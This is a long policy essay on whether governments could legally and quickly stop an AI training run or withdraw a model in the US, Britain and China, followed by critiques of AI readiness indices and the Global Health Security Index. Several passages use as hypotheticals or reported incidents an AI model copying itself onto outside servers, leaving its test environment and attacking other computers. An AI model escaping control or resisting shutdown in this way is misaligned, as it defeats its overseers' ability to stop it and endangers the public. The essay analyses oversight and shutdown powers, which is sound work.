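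An office that misses one call in ten still has about a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) of answering 20 test calls in a row, so a perfect score on 20 calls is weaker evidence than it seems. With 50 calls, the chance falls to about half a percent. Fifty calls a year is roughly one a week, which any government can manage. Washington and Moscow have long tested their hotline every hour, and the new channel between Washington and Beijing could use the same routine.

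## Emergency legal powers over AI developers in the United States, Britain and China

Officials who can be reached at night may still lack the legal power to compel the server company in the hypothetical crisis if it refuses to act. The United States, Britain and China each have laws that come close to letting the government order a company to stop a training run immediately, or to withdraw a model that people already use, but none was written for that purpose.

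An order to stop a training run delays the developer and costs it money, but the run can usually resume later. A government should need stronger reasons to order a model withdrawn, because that cuts off everyone who relies on it, perhaps including hospitals and other government departments.

### American laws written for other crises

The Defense Production Act, the law behind the 2023 reporting duty, lets the President make companies put government orders ahead of other work and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits. Lawyers could dispute even that use, but he was at least demanding a product, and the Act exists to get products made. A shutdown order would instead require a company to stop supplying one.

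Officials' best legal argument would rest on the power to allocate under the Defense Production Act. Commerce Department regulations under the Act provide for a "directive", which can require a company to stop producing something or forbid it to use a particular facility. A government lawyer could argue that a data centre is a facility and forbid its use for one training run. But the regulations reserve allocation mainly for shortages, and nothing is in short supply in the hypothetical crisis. Officials might instead place a priority order for all of the data centre's computing power, which would push the copied model off the machines. A judge could accept this during a real attack or dismiss it as a pretext. The penalties are also weak, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, and it did lapse in autumn 2025, so officials would first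 have to check that it was in force.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 has heavier penalties, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for deliberate violations. The President must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Senator Bernie Sanders declared an emergency over AI in a speech on 2 December 2026, but it had no legal effect because only the President can declare one under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Once an emergency is declared, the President can block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. If a foreign spy had rented the servers, he could forbid the server company to serve that customer. The Act would not help against an American developer's own model, and on a Friday night officials might not know whether the false name hid a foreigner.

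President Trump tried to use the 1977 Act against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in August 2020, with an order that would take effect after 45 days. On 27 September, 52 days after he signed it, a federal judge blocked the ban on new downloads hours before it was due to start. The judge found that the ban probably violated the Act's exception for "informational materials", such as films and publications. A company ordered to withdraw a chatbot could try the same defence, since a chatbot also produces text and pictures. In February 2026 the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly, holding that it does not authorise tariffs.

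Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a power to shut down networks. If the President proclaims a war or a threat of war, he can close any facility for wire communication or put it under government control, with compensation for the owner. A proclaimed national emergency is enough for radio stations. Internet lines probably count as wire communication, though Congress had telephones and telegraphs in mind. Cutting a data centre's lines could stop a copied model from attacking other machines, but a training run can continue without a connection. The President would also have to proclaim a threat of war over what might be one company's mistake, and a foreign government could see the proclamation as a threat.

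The president could also give an order without a statute. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills without one in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later because Congress had not given him that power. The mills stayed open in the meantime, so an unlawful order may work for a while, but officials could not be sure that a company would obey before suing.

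### The route through the courts

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, examines cutting electricity as a way to stop an AI system. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this fast enough. Backup generators and batteries could also keep the system running, as on-site power did in two recent events when data centres lost their connection to the grid.

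Colgan and colleagues set out the possible responses in order of escalation. The developer or cloud provider can disconnect the system voluntarily, the developer can shut the model down, and the data centre operator can shut the building down. If they refuse or fail, officials can try to compel internet companies to cut the connection and, as a last resort, cut the power. Colgan and colleagues judge the legal authorities available for compelling disconnection to be ill-suited, untested or both. They think the realistic route is through the courts if companies do not act voluntarily.

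American courts have helped to shut down dangerous software before. In April 2011 the Justice Department asked a federal court in Connecticut to act against Coreflood, a program that criminals had used to take over hundreds of thousands of computers. The court issued a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant in an emergency before hearing the other side. The order let the government run substitute control servers, which sent the infected machines a command to stop running the program. Such an order normally lasts at most 14 days, so the other side soon gets a hearing.

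The Coreflood order was based on laws against fraud and illegal interception, and the government could point to criminals who had broken them. If a model copied itself, there might be no criminal, and the owner of the servers might have done nothing illegal. Government lawyers would have to find a legal claim that fits before they could ask a judge for an order, and they could do much of that work now.

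### Proposals from California and Congress

In November 2026 Governor Newsom published recommendations from experts he had convened after the summer's incidents. Under them, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to prepare procedures for shutting down their models and have those procedures verified, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that the shutdown power would be limited to cases where companies refuse to contain a system themselves.

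A day later, two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Act would let states adopt stricter rules. By contrast, a draft that senators were negotiating in September would let the federal government block unsafe models but override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If Congress passed that version, California might lose its shutdown power.

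The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democratic and a Republican congressman introduced in July, is the most specific about who would decide. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

| Proposal | Who could give the order | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
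|---|---|---|---|
| California recommendations | The state | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | Recommendations; related bills before the legislature |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | "Serious and immediate danger" | Outline |
| Senate draft | Federal government | An unsafe model | Under negotiation in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | A system that can cause catastrophic harm | A bill in the House |

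California has moved fastest. On 7 December lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom planned an order allowing agencies to prepare for new AI rules before the legislature passes them. This is sensible, because an agency that waits until a law passes to start hiring and writing procedures will be late.

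None of this helps much if the copy is running somewhere the developer does not control. In the hypothetical crisis, the developer's kill switch would stop its own servers but not the stolen copy. Colgan and colleagues had already criticised existing proposals in October for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to carry out the decision. The Californian plan for verified shutdown procedures partly addresses that criticism, but only for companies that still control their models.

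### The cryptography request

In December 2026 the public learned that the US government had been trying to slow one line of AI research without using any of these laws. Encryption protects online banking and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on such problems. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times had reported that the NSA also wanted to limit further research to a small team that would coordinate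 with the agency.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. Three days later the NSA was pushing back on reports that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

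A formal order would have had a date, a legal basis, a penalty for disobedience and a text that the companies could challenge in court. Because the agency only made a request, outsiders cannot establish exactly what it asked for, and each company could comply fully, partly or not at all.

Asking has advantages. It needs no new law, and the companies could report what they had found without fear of losing control of it. Secrecy also mattered, because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the companies took this seriously enough to restrict access. But a government request carries some pressure when the Pentagon has recently excluded one of the companies from its contracts for refusing a demand.

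VandeHei, who approves of the NSA's involvement, also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". The legal basis for holding back those models does not appear to be public, and the companies may simply have agreed. If so, the government knows that frontier developers will cooperate when an agency they respect makes the request and there is time for months of private talks, but it has learned little about what would happen if a small server company refused an urgent request.

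In 1978 the NSA had the patent office impose a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The government lifted the order within months after protests, and a few years later the agency turned to a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could submit papers for review before publication. The 1951 Act applies only to inventions that someone has tried to patent, so it does not cover an AI company that finds a weakness and keeps it to itself.

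### Britain

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers much broader powers, but they can use them only if several tests are met. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. It must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or involve war or terrorism that threatens the country's security. The Act lists the kinds of damage to human welfare that count, including deaths and the disruption of health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water and energy. New rules must be urgently needed, and existing law must be too slow or too uncertain to rely on.

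If an emergency meets the tests, the government can make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, such as requisitioning property or prohibiting specified activities. The monarch normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can act alone if waiting would cause serious delay. Each House of Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they lapse after 30 days, although the government can make new ones. Regulations cannot ban strikes or create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison.

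Ministers could probably use the Act against an AI agent that was shutting down hospital computers. Using it against a training run that had alarmed evaluators would be much harder, because ministers would have to show that serious damage was about to occur. Most frontier developers also train their models abroad, where a British order could not stop a training run. An order could apply to a data centre in Britain or require internet providers there to block a service.

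No British government had used these powers before COVID-19, and ministers chose other laws during the pandemic. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020, and ministers used a public health law from 1984 for the lockdown. Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, told people to stay at home in a broadcast at 8.30 p.m. on 23 March, but the regulations that made this enforceable in England came into force at 1 p.m. on 26 March. For almost 65 hours, the police could not enforce the instruction. Most people followed it anyway, as most frontier developers might follow a request that had no legal force.

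The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. It called safeguards that depend on companies' voluntary commitments "imperfect and fragile", according to Gevao's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon. The Centre proposed an AI bill that would let the government obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to models during a crisis.

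The Centre's claim may be too strong in theory, because the 2004 Act could support all of these orders, but an official who only wants to know which customer is using a cluster cannot reasonably ask for emergency regulations first. The power to obtain information would be useful earlier, when officials are still working out whether there is an emergency. It would also intrude less than a shutdown, and ministers could adopt it on its own if Parliament would not accept the other powers.

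### China

China's 2007 Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to public security. Its four phases are prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. Officials sort most incidents into four levels of severity, which help to determine how senior the authority in charge must be.

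The Chinese government added AI security to its national emergency plan in February 2025, listing it beside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). That September, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines use the same four phases as the wider emergency system and define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. They cover cyberattacks that use AI and tampering with models, and they advise companies to automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

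In China, an order to withdraw a public model is easier to justify than an order to halt a training run. Under rules from 2023, companies must register certain public-facing AI services and pass a security assessment before releasing them. Regulators can order a company to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious. The rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they do not cover a training run.

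To compel an AI developer to act, Chinese officials would have to turn to the Emergency Response Law. It lets local governments restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that could make an accident worse. In a public security incident they can also control the electricity supply in a particular area, a step American officials could not lawfully take quickly. An AI training run that went out of control could plausibly count as either an accident or a public security incident. The law does not mention such a case, though, and the guidelines only advise companies and give officials no powers over them.

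Zhang and colleagues think China's existing AI rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safety measures that apply when a model crosses a set threshold. These requirements would improve the first two phases of the system. The government's powers in the third phase are already broad, and a Chinese company is much less likely than Anthropic to sue the government and win. Chinese officials could therefore probably stop a training run immediately if they learned of a reason to.

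### The case against broad powers

That last comparison is a reason for caution about giving American or British officials the same freedom. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Frazier (2026) warns that concern about catastrophic AI risks could normalise the use of emergency powers by state and federal officials before any emergency has occurred. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published the paper in October 2026.

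There is some evidence that officials would use emergency powers without an emergency. The administration asked companies to pause their cryptography work when nobody had broken encryption. Hegseth threatened to use an emergency production law to win a contract dispute with Anthropic. A power meant for runaway models would be a much stronger threat.

In some AI emergencies, officials need to act before harm occurs. Once a thief has copied a model's weights to several countries, for example, no order can retrieve them. If officials can use emergency powers only after people have been hurt, the powers will be useless in the cases where they matter most, so using them earlier is not always an abuse. The disagreement is about how much evidence officials should need, which depends on whether they can undo the order and whether anyone could undo the harm.

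The current proposals mostly do not define what evidence would justify using emergency powers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" depend on judgement rather than measurement. Whoever holds the power would have to decide under pressure what counts. Legislators can refine the wording in the final bills, but they will have little time to do so if a crisis comes first.

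The most serious objection is concentration of power. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, one cabinet secretary could stop a system after consulting two other officials, and all three would owe their jobs to the President. The secretary could favour one company by stopping its competitor. The secretary could also threaten a company whose chatbot gave embarrassing answers about the government without issuing an order, and courts, which can review orders, rarely see threats.

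### Triggers, expiry dates and judges

The usual reply is to keep the power but limit it. A clear trigger would be an event that an outsider could verify, such as a model leaving its test environment or attacking an outside computer. Either trigger would have applied to the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's September incident would also have qualified, but an order would have added little because the company stopped that run itself within three hours.

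The cryptography case is much harder because the models did what their developers asked, and the danger lay in what they discovered. A trigger that depends on misbehaviour would not cover it, while one broad enough to include dangerous discoveries could apply to much ordinary mathematics and biology. It is probably better to leave discoveries out of the shutdown power and handle them under a separate secrecy law with its own limits, because otherwise they would gradually become the power's main use.

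Expiry dates work well only if renewal is difficult. An emergency under the National Emergencies Act ends after a year unless the President renews it, and presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979. The British rule is stronger because ministers need a vote in both Houses within a week. An initial order pausing a training run could last only 72 hours. That would give engineers time to examine the model, and the disruption would be modest for a company like OpenAI, which voluntarily halted its most important work for 11 days.

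Judges could then decide whether the order should continue. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand protects companies better but may use up critical hours, especially if the judge has never seen a technical case of this kind. A hearing within three days of the order would be a reasonable compromise if the judge can see the secret evidence and has an independent expert to explain it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic shows how much judicial review depends on the wording of the law, since the majority did not think an improper motive mattered under the statute. Legislators who want judges to catch misuse of the shutdown power should make improper motive a ground for overturning an order.

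California's plan allows an order only after a company has refused to act. This limit adds some protection and has little downside, because officials would usually ask first anyway. But the law should specify how long they must wait, because a company could otherwise avoid an order for days by never clearly refusing.

### Hours to an order that holds

Governments could test in advance how many hours would pass between an official's request for an order and the moment when a company would face a penalty for ignoring it. By this measure, the British lockdown took almost 65 hours. The test also has to record whether the order would stand up in court, because Truman's seizure of the steel mills took effect within hours and then failed there.

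American federal courts do not rule on hypothetical cases, so they can't help much to test emergency powers in advance. A government could hold mock hearings instead. Its lawyers would receive a file of evidence on a Friday evening and draft an order. Outside lawyers, paid a bonus if they win, would challenge the order before a retired judge. The cases should vary, because a server company that refuses to disconnect a customer raises different questions from a developer training a dangerous model or a popular model that officials want withdrawn.

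If lawyers produce ten orders, each within 12 hours, and lose four of the hearings, the government should report that it can issue a valid order within 12 hours 60 percent of the time. Reporting a median of 12 hours would be true but misleading, because it would include orders that a judge would overturn.

An examiner should also check whether the government has already drafted the order. For each kind of case, the examiner could ask to see a draft that names the legal basis, the official who signs it, the company that receives it and the technical steps the company must take. A draft should score zero if it refers only generally to emergency powers, higher if government lawyers have reviewed it, and highest if it has survived a hostile hearing. The examiner should repeat the check at least once a year and whenever a law behind the draft expires.

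Governments should publish how often they use these powers and how many orders judges overturn. They should also publish the number of formal requests they make, perhaps after a delay when secrecy matters. Otherwise an administration could report that it had never used an emergency power while using phone calls to slow research and hold back models.

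## Rankings of government AI readiness

Governments would have to start collecting most of the figures suggested so far, such as the hours to a valid order, but rankings of AI readiness already cover nearly every country. One of the best known is the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consulting firm. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 governments and placed the United States first, France second and Britain third.

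### From 69 indicators to one score

A composite index starts with indicators, each a single fact or figure about a country. The Oxford index has 69, grouped into 14 dimensions, which in turn form six pillars. Since indicators come in different units, an index needs a common scale. A usual method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100, and places the others in proportion:

score = 100 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

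If broadband reaches 10 percent of households in the worst-connected country and 98 percent in the best, a country with 76 percent scores 75 out of 100. A yes-or-no indicator, such as whether a government has published an AI strategy, scores 100 for yes and 0 for no. With this method, if the top-spending country doubles its spending on data centres, other countries' scores for spending drop even if their own spending has not changed.

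The next step is to average the indicators into dimensions, the dimensions into pillars and the pillars into a total, and someone has to decide how much each part counts. The 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three pillars and weighted them all equally, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*. The 2025 edition appears to weight its pillars unequally. Iida and colleagues print the pillar scores without the weights, but the weights below reproduce the totals they give for ten countries to within about a hundredth of a point. For Britain, the calculation looks like this:

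| Pillar | Weight | Britain's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | 100.00 | 10.00 |
| AI infrastructure | 25% | 72.49 | 18.12 |
| Governance | 15% | 92.27 | 13.84 |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | 68.93 | 10.34 |
| Development and diffusion | 25% | 68.46 | 17.12 |
| Resilience | 10% | 83.30 | 8.33 |
| Total | 100% | | 77.75 |

The United States scores 88.36 and France 80.81. Britain is third, followed by the Netherlands, South Korea, Germany, Singapore and China, whose totals run from 77.18 down to 76.27 with these weights. Because less than one point separates fourth place from eighth, small choices in scoring or weighting change the order. If all six pillars counted equally, Denmark would rise from 11th to fifth and China would fall from eighth to 12th. If Britain's score on one indicator of average weight dropped from 100 to 0, it would lose about 1.4 points overall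 and fall from third to seventh.

Data errors matter just as much. Oxford Insights published the 2025 index in December and replaced it a month later because it contained incorrect scores. In the first version, as Credit Libanais reported, Britain came second with 77.64 and France third with 77.27. The correction put France three points ahead of Britain. It also moved South Korea from eighth to fifth and China from sixth to eighth, reversing the order reported in Asia Business Daily's *Policy Leadership but Infrastructure Falls Short... Korea's AI Readiness Overtaken by China*. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) had reported a rise to 49th place, which the correction changed to 43rd.

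Comparisons between years are even weaker. China rose from 23rd in 2024 to eighth in 2025, but the indicators and weights also changed, so readers cannot tell from the ranks alone how much China improved. Iida and colleagues believe China's true position is higher, because outsiders can see only part of what its government does. A country's score therefore depends partly on how much its government publishes.

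### What the Oxford index captures of the five requirements

Until 2024 the index measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition is based on a broader question, "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" Neither version is about emergencies, so it would be unfair to fault the index for omitting them, but its title may lead people to assume that a high score means a government is prepared for them.

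The definitions of the pillars show how far each one overlaps with the five requirements.

| Requirement | Closest pillar | What the pillar covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Development and diffusion | Skilled people across the whole economy | Whether any of them work for the government |
| Procurement speed | Public sector adoption | Testing AI in public services and expanding what works | Time from need to use |
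| Compute visibility | AI infrastructure | How much compute and data a country can rely on | Who uses the compute and for what |
| Incident response | Resilience | Social, economic and environmental effects of AI, including security risks | Response times and named owners |
| Emergency powers | Governance | Principles, public sector practice and compliance | Orders to stop or withdraw a model |

The resilience pillar comes closest. Its definition includes "actively monitoring and preparing for new risks to national safety and security", so it is fair to judge the index on this part. But the pillar also covers subjects other than security, and the whole pillar makes up 10 percent of the total score. The evidence also seems to consist largely of commitments and institutions. Iida and colleagues mention membership of the international network of AI safety institutes when discussing East Asia's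 resilience. Kenya, the network's only member from sub-Saharan Africa, ranks 18th globally for resilience, ahead of Canada and the Netherlands. If an indicator records only whether an institute exists, an office with five specialists scores the same as one with 100.

The infrastructure score is a poor guide to compute visibility. The United States scores 91.77 on that pillar, far above any other country, although its government seems to have no general right to be told about large domestic clusters. More data centres raise the score but also give officials more to track. The public sector adoption score may have a similar problem, since a government that scores well for online services may also have more to lose in an attack like the one on Britain's benefits system.

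Procurement gets a little attention in these rankings. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), which compares the main ones, notes that the Oxford index considers whether purchasing systems can handle AI contracts. The Pentagon's system could handle them, but security vetting was still slow.

Switzerland and Libya both score exactly 39.00 for policy capacity, though hardly anyone would believe that their governments are equally good at designing and carrying out policy. The most likely explanation is that the pillar mostly counts published strategies, budgets and international agreements, and Switzerland has few that concern AI specifically. Levy Yeyati warns that scoring based on documents leads governments to "invest for the index", for instance by publishing a glossy strategy because it is cheaper than building the ability it describes.

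### The IMF's index

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covered 174 countries as of 2023. *Beyond the AI Divide*, a World Bank paper (Mandon, 2025), describes its four pillars: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Each pillar is an average of scaled indicators and contributes up to 0.25 to a total between 0 and 1. The indicators include internet access, science education, spending on research and the adaptability of the legal system.

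The IMF uses "preparedness" to mean an economy's ability to adopt AI smoothly. Only two of the five requirements are even distantly related to anything in its index. The index covers science education, which increases the number of people a government could hire, and the adaptability of the legal system, which might allow emergency powers to be created sooner. None of its four pillars covers procurement, compute visibility or incident response.

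Mandon also tested 67 historical, political and economic variables, in many combinations, as predictors of a country's score. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among the most reliable. These are reasonable predictors for a measure of how well an economy can absorb a new technology, since schools and institutions take decades to build. But an index that can be partly predicted from conditions in 1960 is unlikely to reflect a sudden loss of readiness, such as the lapse of most of the Defense Production Act.

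### Do the rankings agree?

Levy Yeyati compared the Oxford and IMF indices with three others, from Stanford University, Tortoise Media and the OECD. The average correlation between pairs of indices was 0.47, where 1 means that two indices' scores rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. When he added two indices of AI governance, the average fell to 0.33. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart and China's were 31 apart, but those of the United States were only four apart.

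In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (July 2026), Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result. They combined the 2023 Oxford index, which covers 193 countries, with the IMF's index, Stanford figures, the United Nations' index of online government and broadband subscriptions. Most of their analyses use the roughly 149 countries with complete data. They report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, which they take as evidence that the measures reflect one underlying national capacity for AI.

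Cronbach's alpha is a common check on whether several scores measure the same thing. In its standardised form it depends on only two numbers, the number of measures (k) and their average correlation (r):

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With five measures, an alpha of 0.93 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.73. By the same formula, Levy Yeyati's average correlation of 0.47 gives an alpha of 0.82, which many researchers would call good. Even his seven indices, with an average correlation of 0.33, would have an alpha of 0.78, because alpha rises as measures are added. The conversion is rough, since his pairs of indices cover different sets of countries. Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing an alpha with a correlation, but the gap between average correlations of 0.73 and 0.47 is real.

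Part of the difference comes from the choice of measures. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues used several that score countries on general digital development, while Levy Yeyati included indices that score them on start-ups, research or respect for human rights. The studies do not conflict on the Oxford and IMF indices, which both include. Levy Yeyati also found that these two agree closely, with a correlation of 0.93 (by coincidence the same figure as the alpha).

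The correlation between two indices also depends on which countries are compared. If one index gives six countries the scores 10, 30, 50, 80, 82 and 84, and another gives them 12, 28, 52, 84, 82 and 80, the correlation is above 0.99, yet the two indices rank the top three in opposite order. A study of 149 countries at all income levels includes many easy comparisons, such as the Netherlands with Niger. Stanford's ranking covers only 36 countries, most of them fairly strong in AI. According to TechRepublic's *Stanford Report*, its 2024 edition ranked China second, India fourth and the United Arab Emirates fifth. The 2025 Oxford index ranks them eighth, 27th and 19th.

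Some of the disagreement is probably error. Levy Yeyati found an average correlation of only 0.58 among the innovation and research components of six indices, so the indices differ even on the same subject. For AI crises, the disagreement at the top matters most, because frontier developers and the largest data centres are concentrated in a few countries. The rankings are least helpful for telling those countries apart.

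### Why agreement does not show that a score predicts anything

Even perfect agreement among the indices would not show that they predict outcomes, partly because they share components. The IMF's index includes internet access and the United Nations' index includes telecommunications, so both will tend to agree with a count of broadband subscriptions. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and ran checks to allow for it.

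Indices that share no data can also agree because the things they measure have a common cause. Rich countries with good schools tend to have fast internet, many researchers and well-drafted strategies, so indices of any of these will put similar countries near the top. This agreement is not evidence that those countries would cope best if an AI model escaped, though wealth may well help a government in a crisis.

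Testing these rankings would require evidence from later events. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues used data from 2019 to 2023 to test whether higher readiness came before improvements in online government and broadband, and to examine what happened after countries adopted their first AI strategy. The effects were small and statistically uncertain. Five years may be too short to see much, and better online services would be weak evidence of how well a government handles an emergency.

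A statistical audit also cannot show whether a ranking predicts anything. The methodology of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a newer edition of one of the two indices Levy Yeyati added, reports an independent audit of how its scoring choices affect the results. It also states that the index records which measures exist and does not directly assess whether they work. Such an audit can show that a ranking would change little under different weights, but testing its predictions requires a crisis that hits many countries soon after they are scored. AI has not yet caused one, but COVID-19 began within months of the first Global Health Security Index.

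## The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the first Global Health Security Index in October 2019. It scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. On 31 December the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, and within months nearly every country in the index faced the same new virus. COVID-19 is therefore the best test so far of whether a readiness score predicts anything, though researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

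### How the index scored 195 countries

Researchers at the Economist Intelligence Unit answered 140 questions about each country, such as whether it had a training programme for epidemiologists. They combined the answers into 34 indicators and six categories, and then into a total score from 0 to 100. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries advised on the weights. The funders included Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Karnofsky wrote about transformative AI.

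The index counted only public evidence, so a country lost points if it had a capacity but had published nothing about it. Its makers invited all 195 governments to check their data, and 16 responded.

The world average was 40.2, and even the 60 high-income countries averaged only 51.9. The makers concluded that no country was fully prepared, which proved correct. But they also ranked the United States first and Britain second, and they labelled every country with at least 66.7 points "most prepared". Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, list the scores by category. New Zealand, which tied for 35th place, makes a useful comparison:

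| Category | United States | Britain | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 83.1 | 68.3 | 55.0 |
| Detection and reporting | 98.2 | 87.3 | 36.7 |
| Rapid response | 79.7 | 91.9 | 58.1 |
| Health system | 73.8 | 59.8 | 45.2 |
| International norms | 85.3 | 81.2 | 59.4 |
| Risk environment | 78.2 | 74.7 | 77.2 |
| Total | 83.5 | 77.9 | 54.0 |

By 15 May 2020, New Zealand had recorded about four COVID-19 deaths per million people, the United States about 260 and Britain about 495. The index's country rankings did not predict this order. The index included some American weaknesses that the overall score obscured: the country ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in its government.

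The WHO has its own measure, the Joint External Evaluation, introduced after the 2013–16 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, describe it as a voluntary, externally validated assessment of 19 technical areas, which 96 countries had completed. The WHO designed it to help countries track their own progress, not to compare them, but others have averaged the 19 areas into a single score. In Haider and colleagues' data, that score had a correlation of 0.82 with the index. This is weak evidence that either is accurate, because the index's researchers took much of their information from published Joint External Evaluations.

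### The first tests

Most early studies found a positive correlation between countries' scores on the index and their COVID-19 deaths, although people had expected higher scores to go with fewer deaths.

Haider and colleagues tested two predictions. One was that well-prepared countries would find their first case sooner. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had reported cases, all linked to travel from China. High-scoring countries found their first case slightly sooner, but timing depended mainly on how many infected travellers were likely to arrive, which the researchers estimated from flight data. Once they excluded Nepal, an outlier, this risk accounted for about 63 percent of the variation in detection times, and adding the index explained very little more.

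The other prediction was that countries with higher scores would have fewer deaths per million people. Instead, they tended to have more, with a correlation of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation. After Haider and colleagues adjusted for the age of the population, neither score was clearly related to deaths up to 1 July. Each additional percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with about 10 percent more deaths.

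Abbey and colleagues ranked 36 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, by cases, deaths, tests and recoveries on 15 May 2020, then averaged the four ranks. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd, Britain 35th and the Netherlands last. The correlation between this ranking and the index's ranking was −0.41, so countries that the index ranked higher tended to do worse.

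This study's recovery rates are flawed. New Zealand's was 124 percent, which would mean that more people recovered than fell ill. Britain's was 0.45 percent, presumably because Britain hardly counted recoveries. The flaw pushed Norway, which ranked 16th for deaths, down to 26th overall. It matters less for Britain, which ranked 33rd for deaths alone.

*Explaining covid-19 performance* (Baum, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.35 between index scores and national death rates as of 19 October 2020. In *Global Health Security Index not a proven surrogate for health systems capacity*, Alhassan, Nketiah-Amponsah and colleagues (2023) also found more cases and deaths in higher-scoring countries. Their estimate of about 157,000 additional cases for each point on the index suggests that they used national totals, which depend heavily on population. They found one relation in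 the expected direction, with about 0.6 more fully vaccinated people per hundred for each point. But rich countries bought most of the early vaccines, so this may reflect wealth more than preparation.

A review by Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, found 12 studies that compared the index with deaths. Seven reported more deaths in higher-scoring countries, three reported fewer and three found no clear link. One study counts twice because its result reversed over time. These counts are weak evidence for which result is right, since many of the studies used the same flawed figures.

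### Why the early comparisons were unfair

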